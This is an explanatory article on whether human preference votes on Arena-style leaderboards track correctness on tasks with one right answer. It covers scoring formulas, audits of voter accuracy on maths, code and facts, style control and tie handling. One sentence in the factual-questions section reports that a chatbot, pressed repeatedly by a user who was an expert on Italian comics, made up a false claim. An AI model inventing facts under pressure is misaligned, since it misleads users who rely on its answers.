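# Human preference votes on tasks with one right answer: why they may not track correctness

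## How paired votes are used to score answers that can be checked

Human preference voting is a way to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person types a request, reads two models' answers and picks the better one, and a statistical formula turns many votes into one score per model. Arena is the best-known site that works this way. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, called Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

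Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) argued in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the site, that a program can hardly grade answers to open-ended problems, so people have to compare them. But visitors can type anything, and much of what they type is arithmetic, code or questions of fact, where an answer is right or wrong whatever the reader thinks of it. The original design left open whether votes on those requests measure correctness or something else.

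### From one vote to a leaderboard

A visitor to Arena writes a request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before choosing one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count toward the rankings, so a model's reputation should have little effect.

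Voters get no marking scheme. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method, uses comparisons instead of absolute marks because it is hard to set a consistent rubric for so many people. Arena's guidance to voters, in *How It Works*, is to decide which answer "best fits your needs". That may mean the correct answer, but voters are not required to check.

After each vote, the site draws two new models and the user can continue the conversation. A redesign in May 2025 gave both models the previous winning answer as context (LMArena, 2025). About 70% of votes are the first in their session, so this affects a minority. In votes after the first, a mistake in the previous winning answer becomes part of the context for both new models.

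The pooled votes go into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Each language model has a strength, written θ, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θB − θA))

If models A and B are equally strong, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning the vote, and that chance approaches 100% as A's lead in strength grows. A computer looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models never faced each other, because they share opponents. Arena also uses an extended version of the formula that removes the estimated effect of style, such as an answer's length.

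In its first months the site instead used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. An Elo rating changes after every game, by an amount that depends on how far the result differed from the prediction, so recent games count more than old ones. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site, gave two reasons for the switch to Bradley–Terry. Most language models, unlike chess players, do not change after release, and the site has the full record of votes, so the order of the games need not matter. The new ratings were also more stable.

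The published scores still use the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* converts the Bradley-Terry parameter θ to this scale by multiplying it by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adding any constant. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe Arena's rescaling as purely cosmetic because it doesn't change any prediction. The constant is chosen by convention. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena fixed an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and scored every other model relative to it.

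Suppose voters compare A and B 100 times. A wins 50 votes, B wins 30, and 20 are ties. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so A gets credit for 60 wins and B for 40. The gap in strength that predicts a 60% win rate is ln(60/40), or 0.405, and multiplying by 174 converts this to a lead of about 70 Elo points.

The same arithmetic can convert scores back into expected vote shares. On November 22, 2026, the top two models on Arena's leaderboard had scores of 1,527 and 1,520. With a 7-point gap, the leader should win 51% of the votes between them. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model far down the list at 1,305, should still win about 22% against the leader. Because gaps near the top are so small, Arena shows the best and worst rank that the statistical uncertainty allows beside each model's rank.

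### Requests with a checkable answer

A deterministic task is a request with a well-defined answer that someone can check. If a shop cuts the price of an $80 jacket by 25% and then takes another 10% off at the till, the customer pays $54. An answer of $52, which comes from adding the two discounts together, is wrong even if its steps are neatly set out. Programs can be checked with tests. A function that should return the second-largest distinct number in a list must return 3 for the list 5, 5, 3, so a version that sorts the list and takes the second entry fails because it returns 5. The answer to a factual question, such as the capital of Australia, can be checked in a reference work.

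A vote for $52 over $54 in the jacket problem is an error, but a request for a poem about autumn has no right answer to check votes against. Two readers can disagree about which poem is better without either being mistaken, and their preference is itself worth measuring. Chiang and colleagues found some disagreement of this kind when they asked graduate students to fact-check and compare answers from a sample of Arena votes. Two such experts agreed on about 79% of the comparisons for one pair of models and 90% for another. They disagreed mostly on requests without a true answer, where either response could be considered better.

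Both kinds of request go into the same pool. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes the site had released, covering 53 models from April to July 2025. Model A won 35.8% and Model B 36.7%, and the other 27.5% were ties or "both bad". When the researchers grouped the requests by topic, programming and software development made up about 30%. The site had tagged 8,035 requests, about 6% of the total, as mathematics.

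The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times with only minor changes of wording. It has one right answer, three, and users pass it around as a test of models. More than 1,000 entries contained only a greeting. Voters picked a winner in 79% of those, though the two replies often barely differed, so a vote for one side is weak evidence that the voter saw a substantive difference.

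Topic tags overstate how many requests have a checkable answer. Jung and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to pick out the mathematical requests with a definite, verifiable answer, and only 2,773 of the 8,035 qualified. Programming requests also vary, from repairing a function that fails its tests, which can be checked, to making an attractive web page, which mostly cannot. Factual questions are spread across many other topics. The filtered mathematical requests alone account for 2% of votes, so the total share of votes on checkable requests is higher, and how much higher depends largely on how many programming requests specify what a correct answer must do.

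Programming's share of the votes appears to have grown. In conference slides, Chiang and colleagues put coding at 19% of 1.5 million votes, and in November 2026 Arena listed 3,086,586 votes under software and IT services, a third of the total. The two categories may not cover the same requests, so part of the rise could come from how requests were labelled, although LMArena also reported a substantial increase in coding requests in 2025. The site's visitors partly explain why programming is so common. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and the topics that Jung and colleagues found suggest that many are software developers.

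### Why voting spread to these tasks

The site sets no questions of its own, and its formula treats a vote on a sum the same way as a vote on a poem. Voting therefore came to be used on tasks with one right answer largely because visitors asked such questions. It remained attractive for these tasks for practical reasons, most obviously cost. Visitors write the questions and judge the answers in return for free use of the models, whereas the graduate students in the study by Chiang and colleagues needed three to five minutes for each comparison.

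Visitors also keep supplying new questions. A fixed test loses value once its questions leak into the data developers use to train their models, because a high score may then reflect memorization. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the 2025 votes, notes that different pairs of models almost never face the same request. Grading these requests against reference answers would therefore require a new answer key for nearly every vote. Chiang and colleagues argued that for many complex tasks, a definitive answer is hard or even impossible to establish.

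Questions can be kept fresh without voting, however. The same paper sorts tests of language models by whether their questions are fixed or live, and by whether the grading uses a known answer or human preference. Its example of live questions with known answers is Codeforces, a site whose regular programming contests come with new problems and automatic tests. Somebody has to write those problems and tests, but where they already exist, the case for voting is weaker. In the documentation for its own voting tool, NVIDIA recommends letting people decide when there is no ground truth, and using another metric when one can measure the ground truth.

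Whether a vote for a wrong answer counts as an error also depends on what the score is for. In their slides, Chiang and colleagues call "human satisfaction" the ultimate metric. By that standard, a vote for a pleasant answer with a wrong number in it is valid, because the voter was satisfied. But the same vote can mislead a company that uses the leaderboard to find out which model will handle its invoices or code correctly.

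### Pairs, rankings and absolute levels

Votes can fail to track correctness in three separate ways: they can favor the wrong answer in a pair, rank models in the wrong order, or misrepresent a model's absolute level of ability.

Suppose model A answers 90% of a set of deterministic tasks correctly, model B answers 85% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only A is right on 13.5% of the tasks, and only B is right on 8.5%. These pairs are discriminative, meaning they have exactly one correct answer. The other 78% are non-discriminative because both answers are right or, rarely, both are wrong.

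In a discriminative pair, where only one answer is correct, the voter errs by choosing the wrong answer or calling the two equal. In a non-discriminative pair, where both answers are correct or both are wrong, correctness gives the voter no reason to prefer either, yet a vote for one of them moves the scores as much as any other vote.

If voters always pick the correct answer in a discriminative pair, but choose B in 60% of the remaining pairs because they like how it explains things, A wins only 44.7% of all votes and B leads by about 37 Elo points. This ranking is wrong even though no voter preferred a wrong answer to a right one. If voters instead pick the correct answer in only 70% of discriminative pairs and choose at random in the rest, the ranking is right, with A winning 51% of the votes and leading by about 7 points. How often real voters pick the correct answer and how closely real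 rankings agree with accuracy therefore need to be measured separately.

The score gap doesn't show how accurate the models are in absolute terms. A much worse pair, with one model correct on 15% of tasks and the other on 10%, would have the same gap as the earlier pair, which was nearly always right. The better model alone is right on 13.5% of the tasks and the other alone on 8.5%, exactly as before, so with the coin-tossing voters the better model again wins 51% of the votes and leads by 7 points. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all predictions unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

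The "both are bad" button expresses an absolute judgment, but a formula based on differences between scores cannot use it to lower both scores at once. The judgment also shifted over time as people became harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed in that time. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. But in 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

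Across the whole site, the two changes nearly cancelled out. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 should score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. The data cover all kinds of requests and include no text, so they cannot show how many of those votes were about errors. They do show that the share of "both are bad" votes cannot be treated as a failure rate with the same meaning from year to year.

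## What voters choose when one answer is right and the other wrong

On Arena's mathematics questions, voters chose a correct answer over an incorrect one about 74% of the time. Jung and colleagues got this figure by having language models grade both answers in a sample of the site's 2025 votes. The figure measures these choices directly, but its meaning depends on how the researchers graded the answers and counted the votes.

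### An audit of mathematics votes

The audit covered the 2,773 requests with a definite answer among the 8,035 tagged as mathematics. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, separately read each request with its two answers and decided whether each answer was correct. The researchers kept the 2,143 requests on which the models agreed.

Of the 2,143 pairs, 67% had two correct answers, 23% had exactly one, and about 10% had none. In the roughly 490 pairs with exactly one correct answer, that answer won about 360 times and did not win roughly 130 times. These counts are calculated from the percentages the paper gives for voters' choices.

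If the 490 votes are independent, the 74% rate has a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 490), or about 2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 78%.

If voters guessed at random between the two answers, they would pick the correct one 50% of the time. If 48% of voters recognized the correct answer and the other 52% guessed, the correct answer would get 74% of the votes. So voters do respond to correctness, and the more accurate model gains votes from these pairs, but a large minority of the votes don't go to the right answer.

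Jung and colleagues found that voters' wrong choices involved complex formulas and calculations that demand precision, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots. The jacket with two successive discounts is one example. Jung and colleagues don't report counts by problem type, so it isn't clear whether voters do worse on these problems than on other mathematics or whether people just ask about them often.

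### Ties, labels and missing cases

The paper does not explain how votes for "tie" or "both are bad" were counted in the 74%. The phrase "selected the correct answer as the winner" suggests that a tie counts as a failure. The researchers state that they excluded ties from other analyses, which also suggests that they included them here.

The treatment of ties makes a large difference. Suppose 15% of the votes on discriminative pairs were ties or "both are bad". If the researchers counted these as failures to choose the correct answer, only 11% of all votes went to the wrong answer, and the correct answer won 87% of the votes that named a winner. If the researchers left them out, the wrong answer won 26% of the votes that named a winner. We can safely conclude only that at most about a quarter of votes went to the wrong answer.

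The paper also reports a Spearman correlation of 0.71 between correctness and human preference, without defining either quantity. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly. The 0.71 probably compares models' accuracy with their win rates, or covers only the discriminative pairs. A correlation across individual votes in the whole sample could hardly exceed 0.5, because most pairs had two correct answers and voters still named a winner in 56% of those, which adds a lot of variation unrelated to correctness.

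The correctness labels are another weak point, because neither grader had a reference answer. According to the instructions in the appendix, the grader saw the request and both answers together, and had to give a verdict and a reason for each answer. Jung and colleagues had people check the language models' labels on a separate set of political questions, but report no such check for the mathematics.

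Language models sometimes make mistakes when judging which answer is correct. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini on pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The models chose correctly in 86% to 90% of pairs from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, and in 78% to 84% of pairs from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Sums about discounts and taxes are much easier than these problems, and the graders in the Arena audit were newer models that had to agree with each other, so their labels are probably more accurate than these rates suggest.

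The remaining label errors could bias the result in either direction. Suppose 10% of the 490 pairs really had two correct answers. Voters would pick the answer labelled correct in about 28% of those pairs, half of the 56% in which they pick a winner. For the overall rate to be 74%, they would have to pick the correct answer in about 79% of the genuine discriminative pairs. On the other hand, if both graders and the voter mistake a neat but wrong solution for a correct one, the audit records a vote for the correct answer.

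The agreement filter probably overstates how often voters pick the correct answer. It dropped 630 requests, more than the number of discriminative pairs that remained. These were probably harder problems, since two strong models disagreed about at least one answer, and voters may have struggled with them too. If half of the 630 were discriminative and voters picked the correct answer in half of those, the rate over all discriminative pairs would fall to about 65%. The uncertainty from grading and filtering is therefore larger than the statistical interval of 70% to 78%.

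### Votes against experts who checked the facts

An older check, from 2024, covered requests of all kinds. Graduate students fact-checked Arena answers for Chiang and colleagues, judging 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

The original votes matched the students' choices in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the student and the pair of models. Chiang and colleagues report that the students agreed with each other more often, by 5 to 10 percentage points, and attribute the gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

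The gap varied between contests, though. In the Llama contests, the students agreed with each other 90% of the time but with the voters 73% and 78% of the time. In the GPT-3.5 contests, one student agreed with the voters (83%) more often than with the other student (79%).

The students also favored the stronger model more than the voters did. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81% against Llama, while the two students gave it 89% and 87%. Its win rate against GPT-3.5 was 76% among voters and 83% and 89% for the two students. This gap is consistent with voters missing errors in the weaker models' answers, although the students may also have shared tastes that other users lacked.

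These percentages measure agreement with another person's preference, even if a better-informed one, rather than how often the correct answer was chosen. Some of the requests also had no right answer. The similarity between 73% and the 74% in the mathematics audit therefore means little.

### Code that people can test or run

Programming allows a firmer standard, because tests can show which program works. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built 660 pairs from two collections of programming exercises. Each pair contained a correct solution by a human programmer and a language model's attempt that had failed the tests. Eighteen developers, nearly all with more than two years of experience, judged correctness, with each pair decided by a majority vote of three.

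The developers could try out the code by hand, and each spent an average of 6.8 minutes on a pair. They always rated their confidence as high or very high. They scored 84.9%, but that includes half a point for each undecided pair. They were right on 75.5% of pairs, undecided on 18.8% and wrong on 5.7%.

The same judgments give a success rate of 75.5% if undecided pairs count as failures and 93% if they are excluded. This makes the missing detail about ties in the Arena audit more important. Arena's voters did about as well on mathematics as these developers did on code if the audit counted ties as failures, but much worse if it excluded them.

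Differences in programming habits may have helped the developers identify the correct program, because a human wrote every correct one and a model wrote every incorrect one.

Other researchers asked annotators to judge one program at a time. In *CoSQA+* (2024), experts wrote tests for 1,000 combinations of a search query and a piece of code to check whether the code did what the query described. Annotators who worked without those tests reached the right verdict 89.1% of the time. That accuracy is easier to reach than it looks, because annotators don't need tests to reject code that has little to do with the query.

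A program can also be useful even if it fails its tests. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), programmers rated the value of 290 generated programs. They rated 75 of the 77 passing programs and 90 of the 213 failing ones at least "somewhat useful". A programmer may see that a failing program needs only a small repair, so a vote for it doesn't always mean the voter overlooked the fault.

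Most people who vote on code in a chat window judge it by reading. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built BigCodeArena, a voting site that runs both programs and lets the voter use the results, edit the code and run it again. The site shows nothing until both programs have finished, so that voters don't simply favor the faster one.

Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 language models to predict about 4,700 of the site's votes. Thirteen did better when they were shown what happened when the code ran; GPT-4o, for example, improved from 54.6% to 63.8%. This suggests that voters based their choices partly on how the programs behaved. But many requests were for web pages and games, where the less attractive program may still work, so votes on them don't show how often people choose the program that passes its tests.

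A newer set of votes has the same limit. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 votes from Code Arena, Arena's site for programming tasks, where users try out two finished websites. The paper excluded ties, votes cast after less than one minute or more than ten minutes of use, and pairs in which either website failed to build. The last filter makes sense for studying preferences between working websites, but it removes the clearest cases of a right answer paired with a wrong one, in which one program works and the other doesn't.

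Voters can seem indifferent to correctness when a study combines pairs that have one correct answer with pairs that have two. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers chose between ChatGPT's answers and human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Their preferences showed no relationship to their own ratings of correctness. One explanation the researchers offer is that both answers were often correct, so correctness would rarely have given developers a reason to prefer one.

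### Factual questions

The evidence on factual questions is thinner. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The correct answer is Edmund Gwenn if the user means the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough if they mean the 1994 remake. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer.

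To check these scores, university annotators compared 96 pairs of answers, with background on the intended meaning provided. They judged the two answers equally good in 39 pairs. In the other 57, they preferred the higher-scoring answer 41 times (72%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 82%).

This result is close to the 74% for mathematics, but the interval is wide enough to fit a noticeably higher or lower rate. The purpose was to test the automatic score, and in each of the 16 disagreements either the score or the person could have been wrong. The score also rewards correct extra detail, so some preferred answers may have been more complete rather than right where the other was wrong.

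Another part of the study shows more clearly that people sometimes accept errors. Annotators read a conversation and decided whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. In six cases they accepted an answer that conflicted with the meaning the researchers assigned to the question, even though they had that meaning in front of them.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of a sample of 50 conversations. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model until it made up something the user could recognize as false. These cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate how much a voter's own knowledge matters.

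### Why the rates differ

The studies used different standards, so their percentages are not repeated measurements of one quantity.

| Study | Material | Who judged | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Mathematics with a definite answer | Arena visitors | Two language models that agreed | 74% chose the correct answer |
| Chiang and colleagues | Requests of all kinds | Arena visitors | Students who checked facts | 73–83% agreement |
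| Liu and colleagues | Programming exercises | Majority of three developers | Tests | 75.5% right, 18.8% undecided, 5.7% wrong |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Ambiguous factual questions | University annotators | Language model with a reference answer | 72% of decided preferences |

Some of the variation comes from how researchers combine judgments. Each vote in the mathematics audit came from one person, while Liu and colleagues took the majority vote of three developers. If three voters each have a 74% chance of being right and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 83% of the time. Majority voting could explain a gap of 9 percentage points even if the individuals were equally skilled.

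The judges also had different tasks, since the developers had to decide which program was correct, while Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs. A visitor may knowingly choose an answer with a small error because it is otherwise more useful. *SWE-IF* (2025) offers some support for this in programming. Across 31 models, a combination of working code and following instructions predicted human preference substantially better than either alone.

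Some errors are also much easier to see than others. Anyone who runs a game can tell if it crashes when it starts, but a wrong square root in the middle of a solution looks like any other number until someone recalculates it. A voter's knowledge can make up for some of this difficulty, as it did for the comics expert.

Time probably matters too. The students took three to five minutes for each comparison and the developers nearly seven, while Arena's visitors can vote as soon as the answers appear. Liu and colleagues estimate that three developers cost $6.10 per task even at California's minimum wage, so checking Arena's 9.2 million text votes the same way would cost about $56 million. But none of these studies gave similar people the same pairs under different time limits, so it is still unknown how much of the experts' advantage comes from time and how much from skill or from errors that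 are easier to spot.

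## What decides the vote when both answers are right or both wrong

If both answers to the jacket problem give $54, length, layout, tone or a careless click can decide the vote. In the mathematics audit by Jung and colleagues, both answers were correct in 67% of pairs (about 1,436), and voters named a winner in 56% of those (about 804).

Those 804 votes are more than twice the roughly 360 in which a correct answer beat an incorrect one. Pairs with two correct answers would account for more than half of all votes with a winner even if voters had picked a winner in every other pair of the audit.

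The proportion of comparisons in which both answers are right or both are wrong should grow as models improve. If two models each answer 95% of a set of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on about 90% of the questions and exactly one is right on 9.5%. On easy mathematics, then, factors other than correctness decide more of the votes as models improve.

Jung and colleagues do not report how people voted on the roughly 210 pairs in which both answers were wrong. A voter can have a good reason to prefer one wrong answer to another. If one reply gives only "$60" and the other gives $52 and shows that it added the two discounts together, the reader can find and fix the mistake in the second.

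### Explanation style in the mathematics votes

Jung and colleagues suspected that voters were choosing between styles of explanation. They had GPT-5.2 read random samples of the mathematics answers and list recurring traits. They then merged the lists into six traits: conciseness, elaboration, rich structure (such as numbered steps or tables), step-by-step derivation, careful handling of assumptions, and engagement with the user (such as follow-up questions). GPT-5.2 then compared the two answers in each pair and assigned each trait to one answer, both or neither.

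The researchers measured how alike two answers were using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of traits both answers have divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one answer is concise, the other is elaborate, and both show a derivation, they share one trait out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. Identical sets of traits score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

The average was 0.3 for pairs in which both answers were correct and the voter still named a winner, compared with 0.5 for answers paired at random. Jung and colleagues take this to mean that voters choose a winner when one answer stands out in style.

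The labelling method could have produced some of that gap. GPT-5.2 labelled the two answers side by side, which makes contrasting tags more likely. If it tagged exactly one answer in every pair as concise, the two answers in a real pair would never share that tag, but two answers drawn at random from different pairs would share it a quarter of the time. Pairs of correct answers that voters called a tie would be a better comparison. If those pairs scored well above 0.3, there would be much stronger evidence that style differences lead voters to pick a winner.

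GPT-5.2 tagged 50% of winning answers as concise, 48% as elaborate and 39% as richly structured. The similar shares of concise and elaborate answers suggest that there was no majority preference among voters for either short or long explanations.

The percentages are harder to interpret because the paper gives no matching figures for the losing answers. Derivation and careful handling of assumptions were the most common tags overall, but neither was among the top three for winners. Each appeared more than 3,000 times, compared with about 2,250 for conciseness. Perhaps the winners' percentages count only traits that the loser lacked. In that case, the more concise answer won about as often as the more elaborate one.

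An even split between short and long answers is consistent with several explanations. Some voters may prefer short answers while others prefer long ones. The same person may also want one line for a discount calculation and a full derivation for a proof, or people may have chosen at random.

The effect of voters' tastes on a ranking depends heavily on whether they share them. Divided tastes mostly cancel out and shrink the gaps between models. When voters share a taste, every model whose answers suit it gains votes, including models that developers trained to suit it. This can put a less accurate model ahead, as in the earlier example of two models with 90% and 85% accuracy.

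### Ties and greetings

Voters seem to sometimes notice that two answers are equally correct. They declined to name a winner in 44% of pairs with two correct answers, compared with 27.5% of all votes in the same data.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found a similar pattern across Arena requests generally. They had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 requests from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on requests scored 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those scored 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, so a tie reflects the request more than how evenly matched the models are.

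Tang and colleagues also found that rating systems predicted votes 1–3% better, in relative terms, if they ignored ties when updating the scores. But predicting votes better doesn't necessarily mean measuring correctness better. When two models both solve a problem, "tie" is the accurate verdict on correctness. If a leaderboard dropped those ties, the only votes it kept on such problems would be ones decided by something other than correctness.

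When the prompt was a greeting, voters named a winner 79% of the time, more often than on requests as a whole (72.5%) and far more often than on mathematics with two correct answers. Jung and colleagues regard many of these choices as arbitrary. Visitors who are just trying out the site may press any button to see the models' names. Others may have liked the warmer reply.

### How style control works

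Arena's main remedy is style control, which estimates how much certain visible features help an answer win and removes that effect from the scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it with four features: the answer's length in tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The extended Bradley–Terry formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

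As before, θ is a model's strength. Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and its coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. If the answers do not differ in style, every z is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the strengths and coefficients together.

To calculate z for a feature such as length, the method first divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, this gives 20/1,020, or 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it gives 20/60, or 0.33, because 20 tokens are a much larger share of a short reply. The method then rescales these values so that their standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 1, which makes the coefficients for different features comparable.

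LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for answer length. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer's odds of winning are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1. It therefore wins about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, or only 3 to 5 Elo points each.

The coefficients for formatting are small partly because formatting overlaps with length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, and when LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. We cannot fully tell from the votes alone whether length or lists attracted the voter.

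LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, tested whether tone also affected votes. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so some of the difference may come from better models also writing more positive answers. When the formula also included the other features, the tone coefficients were much smaller than the one for length, and the number of emojis made almost no difference.

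Longer answers won much more often on the voting platform run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. The company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives win rates, also raw, of 20% for answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival and 67% for answers 2,000 tokens longer.

Scale AI's version of style control combines the formatting features into one count and adds loading time. Users favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more thorough work, but adds that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Most requests on the platform were conversational, while coding made up 12.4% and reasoning 4%, so these results provide little evidence about how much length matters when people compare two correct calculations.

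The coefficients also vary between sets of votes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Arena's formula to two rounds of votes about models that AI agents had trained.

| Feature | LMSYS | LMArena | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
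| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

With only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, chance explains some of this change. The 95% intervals for length overlap, running from −0.036 to 0.370 in the first round and from 0.242 to 0.559 in the second. Still, lists affected votes far more in both rounds than on Arena. Style coefficients depend on who votes and which answers they read, so these may not hold for other voters or other answers.

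### What the correction removes and what it leaves

Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, and this changes the order of some models. But the formula cannot tell whether an answer's style is only decoration or a result of good work. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

If a model's longer answers are more often correct because they show the working, part of the length coefficient reflects voters' preference for correct answers. The formula deducts that part too from every model that writes long answers, whether the extra text is working or filler. With LMSYS's coefficient, a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rival's loses about 43 points of its lead.

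Tone can also be correlated with correctness. LMArena illustrates its "negative" category with a reply to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters. The reply first corrects the user's wording and then says Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejects this answer may dislike the tone, the error or both. If many curt answers are also wrong, adjusting scores for tone removes some of the penalty for being wrong. One example isn't enough to tell how common that is.

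The correction also does not remove the effects of style features that nobody measured. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government, and added measures of language to the usual ones. An increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a stronger association than for length or bold text in the same analysis. Arena's four-feature formula does not include vocabulary, so any similar effect there stays in the models' scores.

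Features also overlap in the French data. Bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when it was the only feature in the formula, 19% when the researchers added other formatting, and 11% when they also added length and language. Even the full formula predicted the winner in only 64% of the votes used to fit it. The rest must depend on content, unmeasured style, differences between voters or chance. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating the adjusted score as a measure of skill alone.

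Style control can also miss the effect of length when voters have opposing tastes, because its formula has one length coefficient for all voters. If half of them always chose the shorter answer and half always chose the longer one, the coefficient would be close to zero, and style control would change almost nothing even though length had decided every vote. Opposing tastes of this kind could be behind the near-even split between concise and elaborate winners in the mathematics audit.

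### Noise, taste or judgment

Votes are partly noise if people would choose differently when shown the same pair of answers again, and they reflect taste if each person is consistent but people disagree with one another. Distinguishing noise from taste requires several judgments of the same pair, which Arena's data rarely include.

People often disagree about which answer is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers, mostly to open-ended requests. Annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight.

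The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and labelled the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. The amount of detail played a part in 38% of disputed pairs in the first collection and 44% in the second, format in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. But the labels only show how the answers differed, and they would be the same if an annotator had chosen at random between a long and a short answer.

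People also disagree about whether there is a winner. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study of language models as judges, in which two people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as a separate choice and about 81% when the comparison excluded ties. When both answers are correct, one voter may see a tie where another sees a slightly better explanation.

Having the same person judge a pair twice is the more direct test of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one personalized and one that used no personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

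If people always repeat the preferences they really hold and toss a coin otherwise, a repeat rate of 68% means that they held a real preference in only about 36% of the comparisons. This figure is rough because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which would lower the repeat rate. The sample is also small. Treating the 75 judgments as independent gives a 95% interval of 57% to 79% for the repeat rate, and the 17 repeats out of 29 slight preferences are compatible with coin-tossing.

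It is uncertain how far this carries over to mathematics. The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, and two correct solutions to a discount problem may differ much less, which would make choices between them less stable. But people's feelings about the use of their personal information may vary more from day to day than their liking for worked steps, which would make choices between solutions more stable. Repeating the test on pairs of correct solutions would show how many of the audit's 804 choices were lasting preferences.

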